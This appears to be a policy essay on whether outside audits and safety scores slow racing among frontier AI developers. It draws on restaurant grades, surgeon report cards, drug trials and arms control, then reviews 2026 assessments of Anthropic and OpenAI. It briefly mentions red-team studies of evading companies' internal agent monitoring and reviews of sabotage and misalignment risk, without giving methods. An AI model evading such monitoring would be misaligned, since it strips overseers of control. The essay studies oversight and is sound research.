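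Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California over five years. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added illness reports. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began. Its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch, and cases were already falling when restaurants posted the first grade cards. In 1998 the reported salmonella rate fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles and by about 41 percent in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

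Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades, although no county there had changed its policy in those years. The estimated drop in admissions was about 24 percent, compared with 27 percent for Los Angeles in the same data. The original model also assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but food-related admissions were falling there while the others were rising. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and used Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero.

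The best estimate is zero, but the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 18 percent, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell relative to central and northern California, but concede that the difference from the rest of Southern California is insignificant. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. Ho and colleagues tested for this spillover and found no significant sign of it, and a spillover could not explain a decline that began years before the grades.

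The health benefit is therefore unproven, but the findings on scores and revenue still stand because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. Even with 300 to 400 food-related hospital admissions a year in Los Angeles alone, researchers could not settle whether there was a health benefit. Serious AI accidents should be much rarer, so researchers may be able to show that audits improve companies' scores long before they can show that audits prevent harm.

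The restaurant evidence applies best to the everyday reliability of AI, because diners who avoided a dirty kitchen were protecting themselves rather than strangers. Restaurants also had no rival about to take the whole market, so an owner could close for a day to repair a wall without permanently losing the business.

### Surgeons and the sickest patients

Leslie cautioned against applying the restaurant result everywhere (Stanford GSB, 2005). If health insurance plans were graded, for example, they might change their behavior to earn the best grade even if the criteria were wrong.

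New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both kinds of rate in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient learns things that aren't in the records. A surgeon can therefore easily improve a published rate by turning away patients who are sicker than their records suggest.

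Early studies of New York's report cards found large improvements in care, but they looked mainly at patients who had surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used records from Medicare, the American public insurance program for the elderly, to study both surgery patients and everyone who entered a hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons can't change who is in the heart attack group by choosing whom to operate on, so if the report cards had improved care, that group as a whole should have done better.

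They did not. The figures below show how New York and Pennsylvania changed relative to all other states between 1987 and 1994.

| Measure | Relative change after report cards |
|---|---|
| Illness of surgery patients, judged by hospital use in the previous year | About 4 to 5 percent lower |
| Illness of heart attack patients, judged the same way | No decline |
| Deaths within a year among surgery patients | About 1 percentage point lower |
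| Deaths within a year among all heart attack patients | 0.45 points higher, but barely or not statistically significant |
| Return to hospital with heart failure, among sicker heart attack patients | About 2 points higher, on a base of 9.4 percent |

The measure published in the report cards improved because surgeons operated on healthier people. Healthier heart attack patients had more bypass operations and gained little from them. Sicker patients had fewer procedures to widen their arteries and often waited longer for treatment. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

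The report cards' one clear benefit was that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, where care is probably better. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the cards left patients worse off overall during the period they measured, which was at most the first four years. They warn that the long-run effects could be positive if weaker hospitals improved.

Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) draws on this study and a later one to argue that publishing results leads surgeons both to select their patients and to improve their care. Keeping the results private would therefore give surgeons less reason to avoid difficult cases, but also less reason to improve.

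An AI developer can seek an easy audit, much as a surgeon can seek easy patients, by offering auditors its best-protected model or agreeing to tests that it expects to pass. Dranove and colleagues point out that weak surgeons gain the most from easy patients, because they treat those patients almost as well as strong surgeons do. By the same logic, a developer with poor safeguards has the most to gain from a narrow audit, and a rival that trusts the summary may be wrongly reassured.

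Their method also suggests counting failures across everything a company runs, including its internal models, to check whether the count drops as audit results improve. Their own check used Medicare records on almost 1.8 million heart attack patients, and no data on that scale exists for AI incidents. AI developers may also be more tempted to game audits than hospitals were to game surgery results, because an easy audit saves time and hospitals were not racing each other for a prize.

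### Drug developers after a rival's failure

Restaurants and surgeons changed their behavior because customers and patients might read the results. Racing depends on how competitors interpret them. Drug development is the closest test of whether bad news about one project slows others. Companies usually announce when they abandon a drug, and registries list their clinical trials, so a researcher can see what each company knew and what it did next.

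In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed drug projects from 1997 to 2014, focusing on phase II trials, which are usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Only about 16 percent of drugs that enter phase II eventually win approval in the United States. Krieger measured whether companies became more likely to drop a phase II project after a competitor dropped a similar one.

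A rival's failure leaves more of the market for the remaining companies, but it may also show that the science is wrong. Suppose that a drug has a 30 percent chance of success, would earn 100 units if it succeeded, and needs another 25 units of spending. The project is worth 30 − 25, or 5 units. If a competitor with a different type of drug for the same disease gives up, the earnings from success might rise to 120, and the project would be worth 36 − 25, or 11. If the competitor's drug worked in the same way, the company might also lower its estimate of its own chance of success to 20 percent. The project would then be worth 24 − 25, or −1, and the company should stop.

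A company that has already run many tests of its own should pay less attention to such news. In Krieger's model, its estimate of success is

p = u × (public signal) + (1 − u) × (private signal),

where u is how uncertain the project still is. If the failure lowers the public signal by 12.5 points, a new project with u = 0.8 loses 10 points and stops, as above. A mature one with u = 0.2 loses only 2.5 points, is worth 8 units and continues.

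The data fit this pattern.

| The competitor's failed project | Effect on the rate at which others drop their projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same type of drug | More than doubles |
| Different disease, same type of drug | Rises by 18 percent |
| Same disease, different type of drug | No change on average |

Projects in the last stage of trials responded less to all such news, as the model predicts. Two similar drugs might also fail separately for the same reason, which would look like one company reacting to another. Krieger ran several checks for this and concluded that it does not explain the results.

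Companies sometimes said why they stopped a trial. In 2018 the drug company Incyte announced that a cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug that blocked the same enzyme, citing a competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers also ended three trials of its own drug of this type, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

The effect across the industry was modest. Krieger estimates that if companies had not learned from competitors' failures, they would have spent 3.7 percent more time running phase II trials, at a cost of more than $2 billion. But when two firms were pursuing the same idea, one firm's failure could stop the other's project.

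In some ways, drug development resembles frontier AI more than restaurants or hospitals do. Patents and long, expensive trials create a race in which companies rarely benefit from waiting to see how others fare. AI developers use methods similar to one another's, so news about one model is often relevant to others.

A failed drug trial lowers competitors' estimates of what a method can achieve, but a finding that an AI model can break into secure computers raises them, so by Krieger's reasoning it should encourage rivals to continue. Drug companies also stopped because they no longer expected to make money, since a drug similar to one that proved unsafe would probably have trouble winning approval too. An AI developer that reads about a rival's dangerous model usually faces no regulator that would keep its own model off the market.

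The drug evidence applies best to audits that find a technique doesn't work. If auditors showed, for example, that a new training method produced models too unreliable to sell, other developers might well abandon it. If they found that one company's managers had ignored their own rules, rivals would learn little about their own prospects and might expect to win more customers. Krieger found something similar in diseases with few competitors, where companies became less likely to quit after another company's project using a different type of drug failed. Frontier AI also has few competitors.

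Learning quickly about others' failures may also encourage companies to start riskier projects. Krieger's results are consistent with firms taking more chances when several competitors are testing the same type of drug, since they can learn from a competitor's early failure when to stop. AI developers who trusted each other to publish bad results might likewise begin training runs they would otherwise have avoided. That would be reasonable only if the first failure cost money rather than causing a catastrophe.

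### Crash data that companies keep to themselves

Drug companies publish safety results partly because trial registries, regulators and investors expect it. Autonomous vehicle (AV) companies share much less of their safety data. Robohub's *Why companies don't share AV crash data and how they could* describes a 2025 study based on interviews with 12 safety employees at these companies. Each company had built its own data set, and Sandhaus, one of the researchers, had expected the data sets to have far more in common.

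The interviews suggested two reasons, both more about incentives than practical difficulties. First, data on crashes and near misses reveals how a company's machine-learning models and infrastructure work, and assembling it takes a lot of money and expertise. Second, employees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Even sharing such data between teams at the same company could be contentious.

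The first reason is that safety information is especially hard to separate from capability information here. A record of how a self-driving car misjudged a cyclist shows competitors both that the car made a mistake and how its software perceives the road. Removing the technical detail would protect the company but also remove most of what other engineers could learn from the record.

The second reason weakens the hope that developers will learn safety methods from each other's publications. If careful testing helps a company win customers, the company has a reason to keep its methods secret. AI developers still publish some of their methods, but they might publish less if buyers began to choose models mainly on safety.

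Twelve interviews can show what employees believe, but not how much a company would lose by sharing, and there is no comparison group of companies that did share. Still, self-driving companies resemble AI developers more than restaurants do in three ways: there are few of them, they depend on machine learning, and their products can hurt people who never bought them, such as pedestrians. More than one self-driving company can succeed, since they can win different cities. If a lead matters more in frontier AI than in self-driving, AI developers have even more reason to withhold details.

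### Inspections that reveal too much

Countries face a harsher version of the same problem when they try to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why countries spend heavily on arming against each other when, in principle, they could negotiate the same outcome and save the money. According to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, Vaynman's explanation is that each side needs enough information to be sure the other is complying, but that information can also reveal other capabilities or military targets.

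The secrets that inspections expose can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose two countries would each save 3 units by not building a new weapon, but each would sign only if inspectors had at least an 80 percent chance of catching a cheat. Occasional visits would catch half of all cheating and expose secrets worth 1 unit. Thorough inspections would catch 80 percent and expose secrets worth 4 units. The visits catch too little cheating, and the thorough inspections expose secrets worth more than the agreement saves, so both countries build the weapon. They could sign if a better method caught 80 percent while exposing secrets worth only 2 units.

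In Coe and Vaynman's main model, only one side can arm, but they show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can, a case closer to a race between AI developers. The appendix also documents the Cold War negotiations between the superpowers. Such historical cases can make an explanation plausible, but they do not offer as clean a comparison as the one between neighboring counties in California.

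In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that agreements between rival countries become possible when domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, makes a rival's future behavior less certain. Countries that had relied on informal understandings then sign agreements with light monitoring as a hedge, while countries that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspections. An analysis in War on the Rocks, which covers security policy, also finds that countries have reached agreements in both tense and calm periods, though they must balance transparency against secrecy.

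This evidence is most relevant to whether audits can reassure a rival. In arms control, as in a race between a few AI developers, the main audience for inspection results is a competitor, and falling behind may have serious consequences. Checking for hidden training runs would mean examining records of computing use and research plans, which a company would be especially reluctant to let a competitor see.

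Companies have two advantages over countries. An audit of a model already on sale exposes less, since rivals can test the model themselves. Auditors can also examine the secrets and publish only their conclusion. In the example, if a trusted auditor kept three quarters of the secrets from the other side, thorough inspections would expose only 1 unit and both sides would sign. But the other side would have to accept the auditor's word without seeing the evidence, and it would have to take a little more on trust with every passage a company removes from the published summary.

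## Whether AI developers act on published findings

A published finding can change a race only if somebody acts on it, and usually only the company with the fault can fix it. According to a count published in November 2026, AI companies had publicly documented a specific response to about one in seven serious findings. They may have fixed many more faults without telling anyone. In some recent cases, a company changed something around the time of an outside review, although some of the changes began before the findings were public.

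### A count of 1,120 findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, covers 449 frontier model reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations released between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, many of which required no response from a company.

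Casper and colleagues therefore selected the adverse findings. They kept a finding if it rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard. They defined hazards using the developers' own public safety frameworks, so companies can't easily object that they were judged by someone else's standard. This left 211 findings, of which 179 met the criteria for significant risk. The researchers had set these criteria in advance, which guards against choosing, even unintentionally, the findings that companies had ignored.

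For each of the 179, they looked for a "specific and proportionate" response. This meant a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had documented publicly and explicitly credited to the finding.

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
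| Those that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a documented company response | 25 (14.0%) |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 (86.0%) |
| Adverse findings taken up in policy | 40 of 211 (19.0%) |
| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 of 211 (0.5%) |

Governments did not compensate for the companies' lack of response. In the race model by Han and colleagues, exposure has almost no effect on safety in a short race unless the exposed developer loses its chance of winning the prize. A binding order that kept a model off the market could remove that chance, but only one finding in 211 led to binding action of any kind.

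### Repairs that the count would miss

Casper and colleagues would find no response if a company fixed a fault without mentioning the report that identified it. For example, researchers might report that a chatbot gives dangerous advice when a user disguises the request, and the company might train its next model to refuse without citing the report. Companies may keep quiet because describing a fix can draw attackers to older versions that still have the fault, and crediting a critic can look like admitting negligence. The 14 percent is therefore a minimum for the share of significant findings that companies acted on. If they had quietly fixed 65 of the other 154 faults, the share would be half.

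Developers have few occasions to credit outsiders in their own publications. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models' abilities and risks. Developers did 68 percent of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and developers helped fund some of these evaluators.

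A developer that fixes a fault without announcing it makes its model safer but doesn't reassure rivals, because they don't know about the fix. The low number of public responses therefore matters for racing even if companies fix most faults privately. A competitor that reads about a serious fault and hears nothing more may reasonably assume that the company released the model without fixing it.

The count also leaves out findings that never became public. Some are faults that a company corrected before the evaluators published, and counting them would make developers look more responsive. Others are findings that a developer kept from being published, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns can happen when a contract lets the developer withdraw. Most of the 449 reports were also not audits in the strict sense. An academic who tests a public chatbot, for example, has no agreement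 with the company and may get no reply. Developers may respond more to evaluators they invited, but the overall figure of 86 percent doesn't show whether they do.

Most importantly for racing, Casper and colleagues counted mitigations but did not measure release dates. A company that added a filter overnight and launched on schedule could count as having responded, while one that delayed its launch by a month to fix the same fault properly, without saying why, could count as having ignored it. To find out whether findings slow releases, researchers would need to know the company's planned release date before it saw the finding, and companies rarely publish their plans.

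### Changes around outside reviews

OpenAI widened its monitoring of its internal AI agents around the time METR published a review on October 22, 2026. OpenAI described the current system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on October 29. These dates are misleading because they make it look as if OpenAI responded to public criticism within a week.

OpenAI was already changing its monitoring when the review took place from July 21 to August 11, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), so publication in October can't have started the changes. The reviewers, one from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, gave OpenAI's researchers and security staff a 61-page private report. That report may have influenced how far the changes went, and the prospect of a public version may have added some urgency. The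 public review may also have encouraged OpenAI to explain its system openly, which would at least give other developers something to copy.

Review and change are more closely linked in two cases from earlier in 2026, when Anthropic revised its risk reports. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one dated February 11 and one it had received on March 3. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a report on the risk that Anthropic's models would automate research. In the updated review, METR anticipated changes to the report's text.

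In both cases, the reviewers read a draft or a published text, the company prepared changes, and the reviewers looked again. This is how an audit is supposed to work, and the reviews probably influenced the revisions. But Anthropic was revising a written argument, which gives readers a more accurate account of the risk but is a much smaller burden on a company than retraining a model or delaying a release. After the revisions in the May case, the reviewers still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, according to the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

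### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

The best-known case, in November 2026, also concerned the risk that AI will speed up its own development. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress, which Zinner (2026) explains in detail in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic meets the threshold if three conditions hold. It must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve as much in one year as they normally would in two. Automated research, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

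In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the unpublished report, Anthropic conceded that a factor above 2 seemed plausible overall. METR calculated that one set of figures in the unpublished report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

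| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic publishes its risk report, which covers models up to July 15 |
| August 12 to October 29 | METR studies Anthropic's internal data and interviews its staff |
| October 26 | Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares warns that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| November 2 | An amended prospectus says that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
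| November 5 | METR calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold |
| November 9 | Anthropic's document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, says that this model probably has not met it |
| November 10 | A second amendment says that Anthropic has met it |

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They disagreed about how confidently Anthropic could say that it was below the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the day after METR's review, Cotra (2026) thought that Anthropic had by then crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had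 no part in the assessment.

Public scrutiny may not have forced Anthropic's decision, even though the company announced it five days after METR's announcement. In the amendment of November 2, three days before METR published anything, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. Its stated reason also differed from METR's doubts, which were about models from July. Anthropic said that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

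METR may still have influenced the decision before it published. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and staff. Anthropic must also have seen what METR planned to publish, since it had parts of METR's companion assessment removed. METR's questions could therefore have influenced even the November 2 warning. But Anthropic had another strong reason to be candid, because it was about to sell shares and investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out important facts.

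The order of events shows that METR's public report did not first prompt Anthropic to consider the matter, but it is not enough to separate the effects of METR's private work, the share sale and Anthropic's own forecasts. Anthropic could have clarified this by explaining its decision, but two days later Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

It is also unclear how much the decision will slow Anthropic down. The policy's plans for a company at the threshold are to keep thorough records of important development work, use AI systems to watch for suspicious behavior by people and other AI systems, do more security research, and systematically test whether models behave as intended. None of these is a promise to train or release models more slowly. The policy includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot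 commit to following them unilaterally". An outside finding can bring a company to its own threshold sooner, but if crossing it doesn't require a delay, rivals have little reason to feel less hurried.

Companies can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. Such changes make a company's statements harder to compare from one report to the next, though they may well be sensible when a technology moves this quickly.

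### Scores over several rounds

Single cases can't establish how companies usually behave. Two groups have scored AI developers repeatedly, so their scores show whether companies that did poorly improved the next time. Neither group audits the companies, since both rely mainly on what companies publish or tell them.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford, gives companies up to 100 points for revealing how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. In the first round, in 2023, the highest scores among ten companies ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. By 2024 the average was 58, higher than the best score a year earlier. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average then fell to 40, so the apparent success of public scoring did not last.

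Some of that fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 round added questions about training data, usage and monitoring, and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But scores varied widely between companies, with IBM at 95 and xAI and the image company Midjourney at 14 each. Five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have no reason to aim for a high one.

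If they are right, publishing scores can raise the worst performers to an ordinary level without giving anyone a reason to lead. Even that does not seem to work on every company. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, rather than on incentives across the industry. Customers may matter more than scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that companies selling only to other businesses are much more open, scoring on average around five times as many points as the rest on questions about how they built their models. Business buyers often ask for documentation, which fits the argument that audits work through customers. However, there were only four such companies, and those that don't compete at the frontier have fewer secrets to protect.

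The second set of scores is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its reviewers grade companies in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The 2024 grades below come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The later grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

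| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The leading companies' grades rose at first and then stopped rising. In the latest round, one company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. Reviewers may have become stricter, so a lower grade doesn't always mean worse conduct. Still, the gap between companies has clearly widened. Fortune's article on the previous round, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline for their terrible grades. Meta then rose from sixth place to fourth, while the other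 two dropped to an F. These opposite results after the same bad publicity suggest that a company's own priorities matter more than the grade.

The three leading companies all received their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers their preparations for extreme risks from more powerful AI. Anthropic, for example, got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety. Publishing more documents is one of the easiest ways for a company to improve its score, and it can do so without testing for longer.

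Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Three of these four companies had the best grades in the index. The companies might have retreated even further without grading, and there is no comparison group to test this. Still, their commitments weakened over several rounds of grading, whereas one would expect them to become firmer if published grades strongly discouraged racing.

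Developers pay some attention to the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, that wrote their own reports for the 2025 transparency index. The researchers had to write the reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic nevertheless leads the safety index, so a company's participation in one group's index is a poor guide to its grade from another group. Participation also doesn't show that a company acts on the results, and clear public examples of a frontier developer citing its score as the reason for a change are hard to find.

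### Checking the repair

One weakness of both scores and evaluations is that developers don't have to respond to them. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the fault and checking the fix. Restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles returned to issue a new grade, but an academic who reports a fault in an AI model may never test that model again.

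*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets out a procedure for following up on findings, meant for the kind of organization that California's new law provides for. The company would send a written account of what it had done about each finding, and why, to the organization that tested it and to the body that oversees the testers. The testers would then repeat the relevant tests and check whether the repair had caused new faults. A company's promise to fix a problem would no longer be enough to satisfy its critics. If the overseers gave them access to the records, researchers like Casper and colleagues could also count repairs that companies had not made public.

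The proposal would give the full findings only to the company and the oversight body. It would also pool anonymous information about faults that recur in different companies' models, which could help developers avoid each other's mistakes without revealing who is ahead. But a rival that saw only pooled results could not tell whether a particular competitor had fixed its model, so it would have no more reason than before to slow down. To reassure rivals, the public summary would have to name the company and confirm that the repair had passed its retest.

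## What assessors publish and what companies remove

Rivals can react only to the published version of an assessment. The companies had different powers over the text of three assessments that METR published in 2026. The first covered four companies together and avoided comparing them. The second evaluated one company's account of its own safety. The third estimated how fast one company's research was accelerating but left out most of the best evidence. None would let a rival check for itself how carefully a competitor works, but the third revealed a good deal about a competitor's progress.

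### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly they were progressing.

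METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report about all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments. This gave METR somewhat more independence than some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

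The companies still had a lot of influence. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the exercise and METR would not tell anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, so they can't hold the withdrawal against it.

Companies could also remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing passage highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgment was subjective. It did not note the removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims.

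METR held back too. It needs good working relationships with the companies, and it acknowledges that this influenced its offer of a silent exit and made it slower to object to redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. Money was probably not the reason. METR accepts no payment for this work, and according to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on the companies for access to their internal models, which donors can't supply.

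METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. A company can't easily learn from the report that a particular rival is ahead, so the report is less likely to prompt it to chase that rival. But the report is also less reassuring, because a company deciding whether to test for longer needs to know about the rival it fears, not the industry as a whole.

With only four participants, anonymity protects a company's reputation better than it prevents a race. Suppose the report had said that one unnamed company's agents could do something that no other company's agents could. An outsider would see a 25 percent chance that it was any given company, but each of the other three companies would know that it was behind a rival. If the report had instead said that one unnamed company had no monitoring, each of the three with monitoring would see a 33 percent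 chance that any given rival was the one without it, which is too uncertain to justify trusting or distrusting any particular rival.

### Reports on a schedule

METR designed the exercise to assess companies rather than individual models, and to repeat it periodically. The danger it was studying came from AI agents that companies use internally, whatever their release dates. Greenblatt objects to the rush to finish a report before a launch, and a fixed schedule also avoids that.

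METR's published work has moved from evaluating particular models toward examining how companies manage them. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR evaluation reports on particular models since March 2023, with nine from 2025 and two from 2026. In 2026 METR also published six pieces mostly about how a company manages its models: four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two studies in which METR staff tried to evade companies' internal monitoring. The timing of the reviews still depends on when Anthropic publishes its risk reports.

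The change gives companies more reason to redact, because periodic reports also cover models that rivals can't yet test for themselves.

Periodic reports can also arrive late. Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to July 15, and METR's two reviews of it came out about 14 and 16 weeks after that date. If Anthropic was by then improving its models twice as fast as before, it would have made 32 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace in 16 weeks. In the numerical example based on Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, both reviews would have come too late if the danger was only just high enough to make restraint worthwhile, but soon enough if the danger was greater.

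Depth need not cause such delays. METR published its long study of Anthropic's research speed a week after finishing it.

### A critical review that Anthropic let through

The second case is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. Anthropic reportedly had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

In its review, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. It described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

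Anthropic had an obvious reason to use its veto here but did not, so the case is some evidence that developers will tolerate public criticism. It is weaker evidence about what METR would have written without the veto, because an assessor who knows that a company can block a report may soften it in advance, and outsiders could not tell. By October Anthropic had also publicly promised to support independent assessment, so a veto would have been embarrassing if it became known.

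Most of what a rival could learn from the review was about safety, and most of that was discouraging. A company that had assumed Anthropic's safeguards were strong would have had to lower its estimate. In the earlier example of liability for careless testing, a company tests fully only if it thinks its rival probably does too, so complete disclosure of a review like this could make it more likely to cut its own tests. This doesn't justify hiding the result, because a company that slows down because it wrongly trusts its rival may speed up again when it learns the truth.

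Anthropic cut nothing from the review, but some of the evidence was not made public. The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and readers cannot check that judgment without seeing them.

METR has sometimes been able to check what a company left out of its own report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. In March 2026 it gave METR the unredacted version of its next sabotage report. An assessor who has both versions can tell the public whether the missing parts would change a reader's mind. The May review was less helpful here, because METR relied partly on non-public evidence but did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave it out.

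### A verdict without most of its evidence

The third case, published on November 5, is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal figures on training, computing power and test scores for unreleased models, and its forecasts for a future model.

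Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Even so, the published version answered several questions that a competitor might ask.

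| What a rival might want to know | What METR published |
|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving? | On well-specified tasks, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times |
| How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | Most of it, perhaps 80 percent, with substantial uncertainty |
| Does more computing power for training explain it? | No, METR confidently ruled this out |
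| Will something soon stop it? | METR found no bottleneck |
| Can AI already do the most important work by itself? | Not yet, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" |

All of this is capability information. The redactions removed much of what a rival would need to copy Anthropic's methods, but left in the news most likely to alarm that rival. A company can decide to hurry because it believes a competitor has doubled its pace, even if it doesn't know how. The published version even suggested where to invest, since it ruled out more computing power for training as the explanation for the faster pace and favored automated research.

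Other developers may still have learned less from the report than the public did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the result consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.) Companies that use their own models for research also have direct experience of how much those models help. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result was not obvious even to specialists.

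Readers could check part of the estimate. It rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz points out that including unreleased models affected this finding. Someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the old rate.

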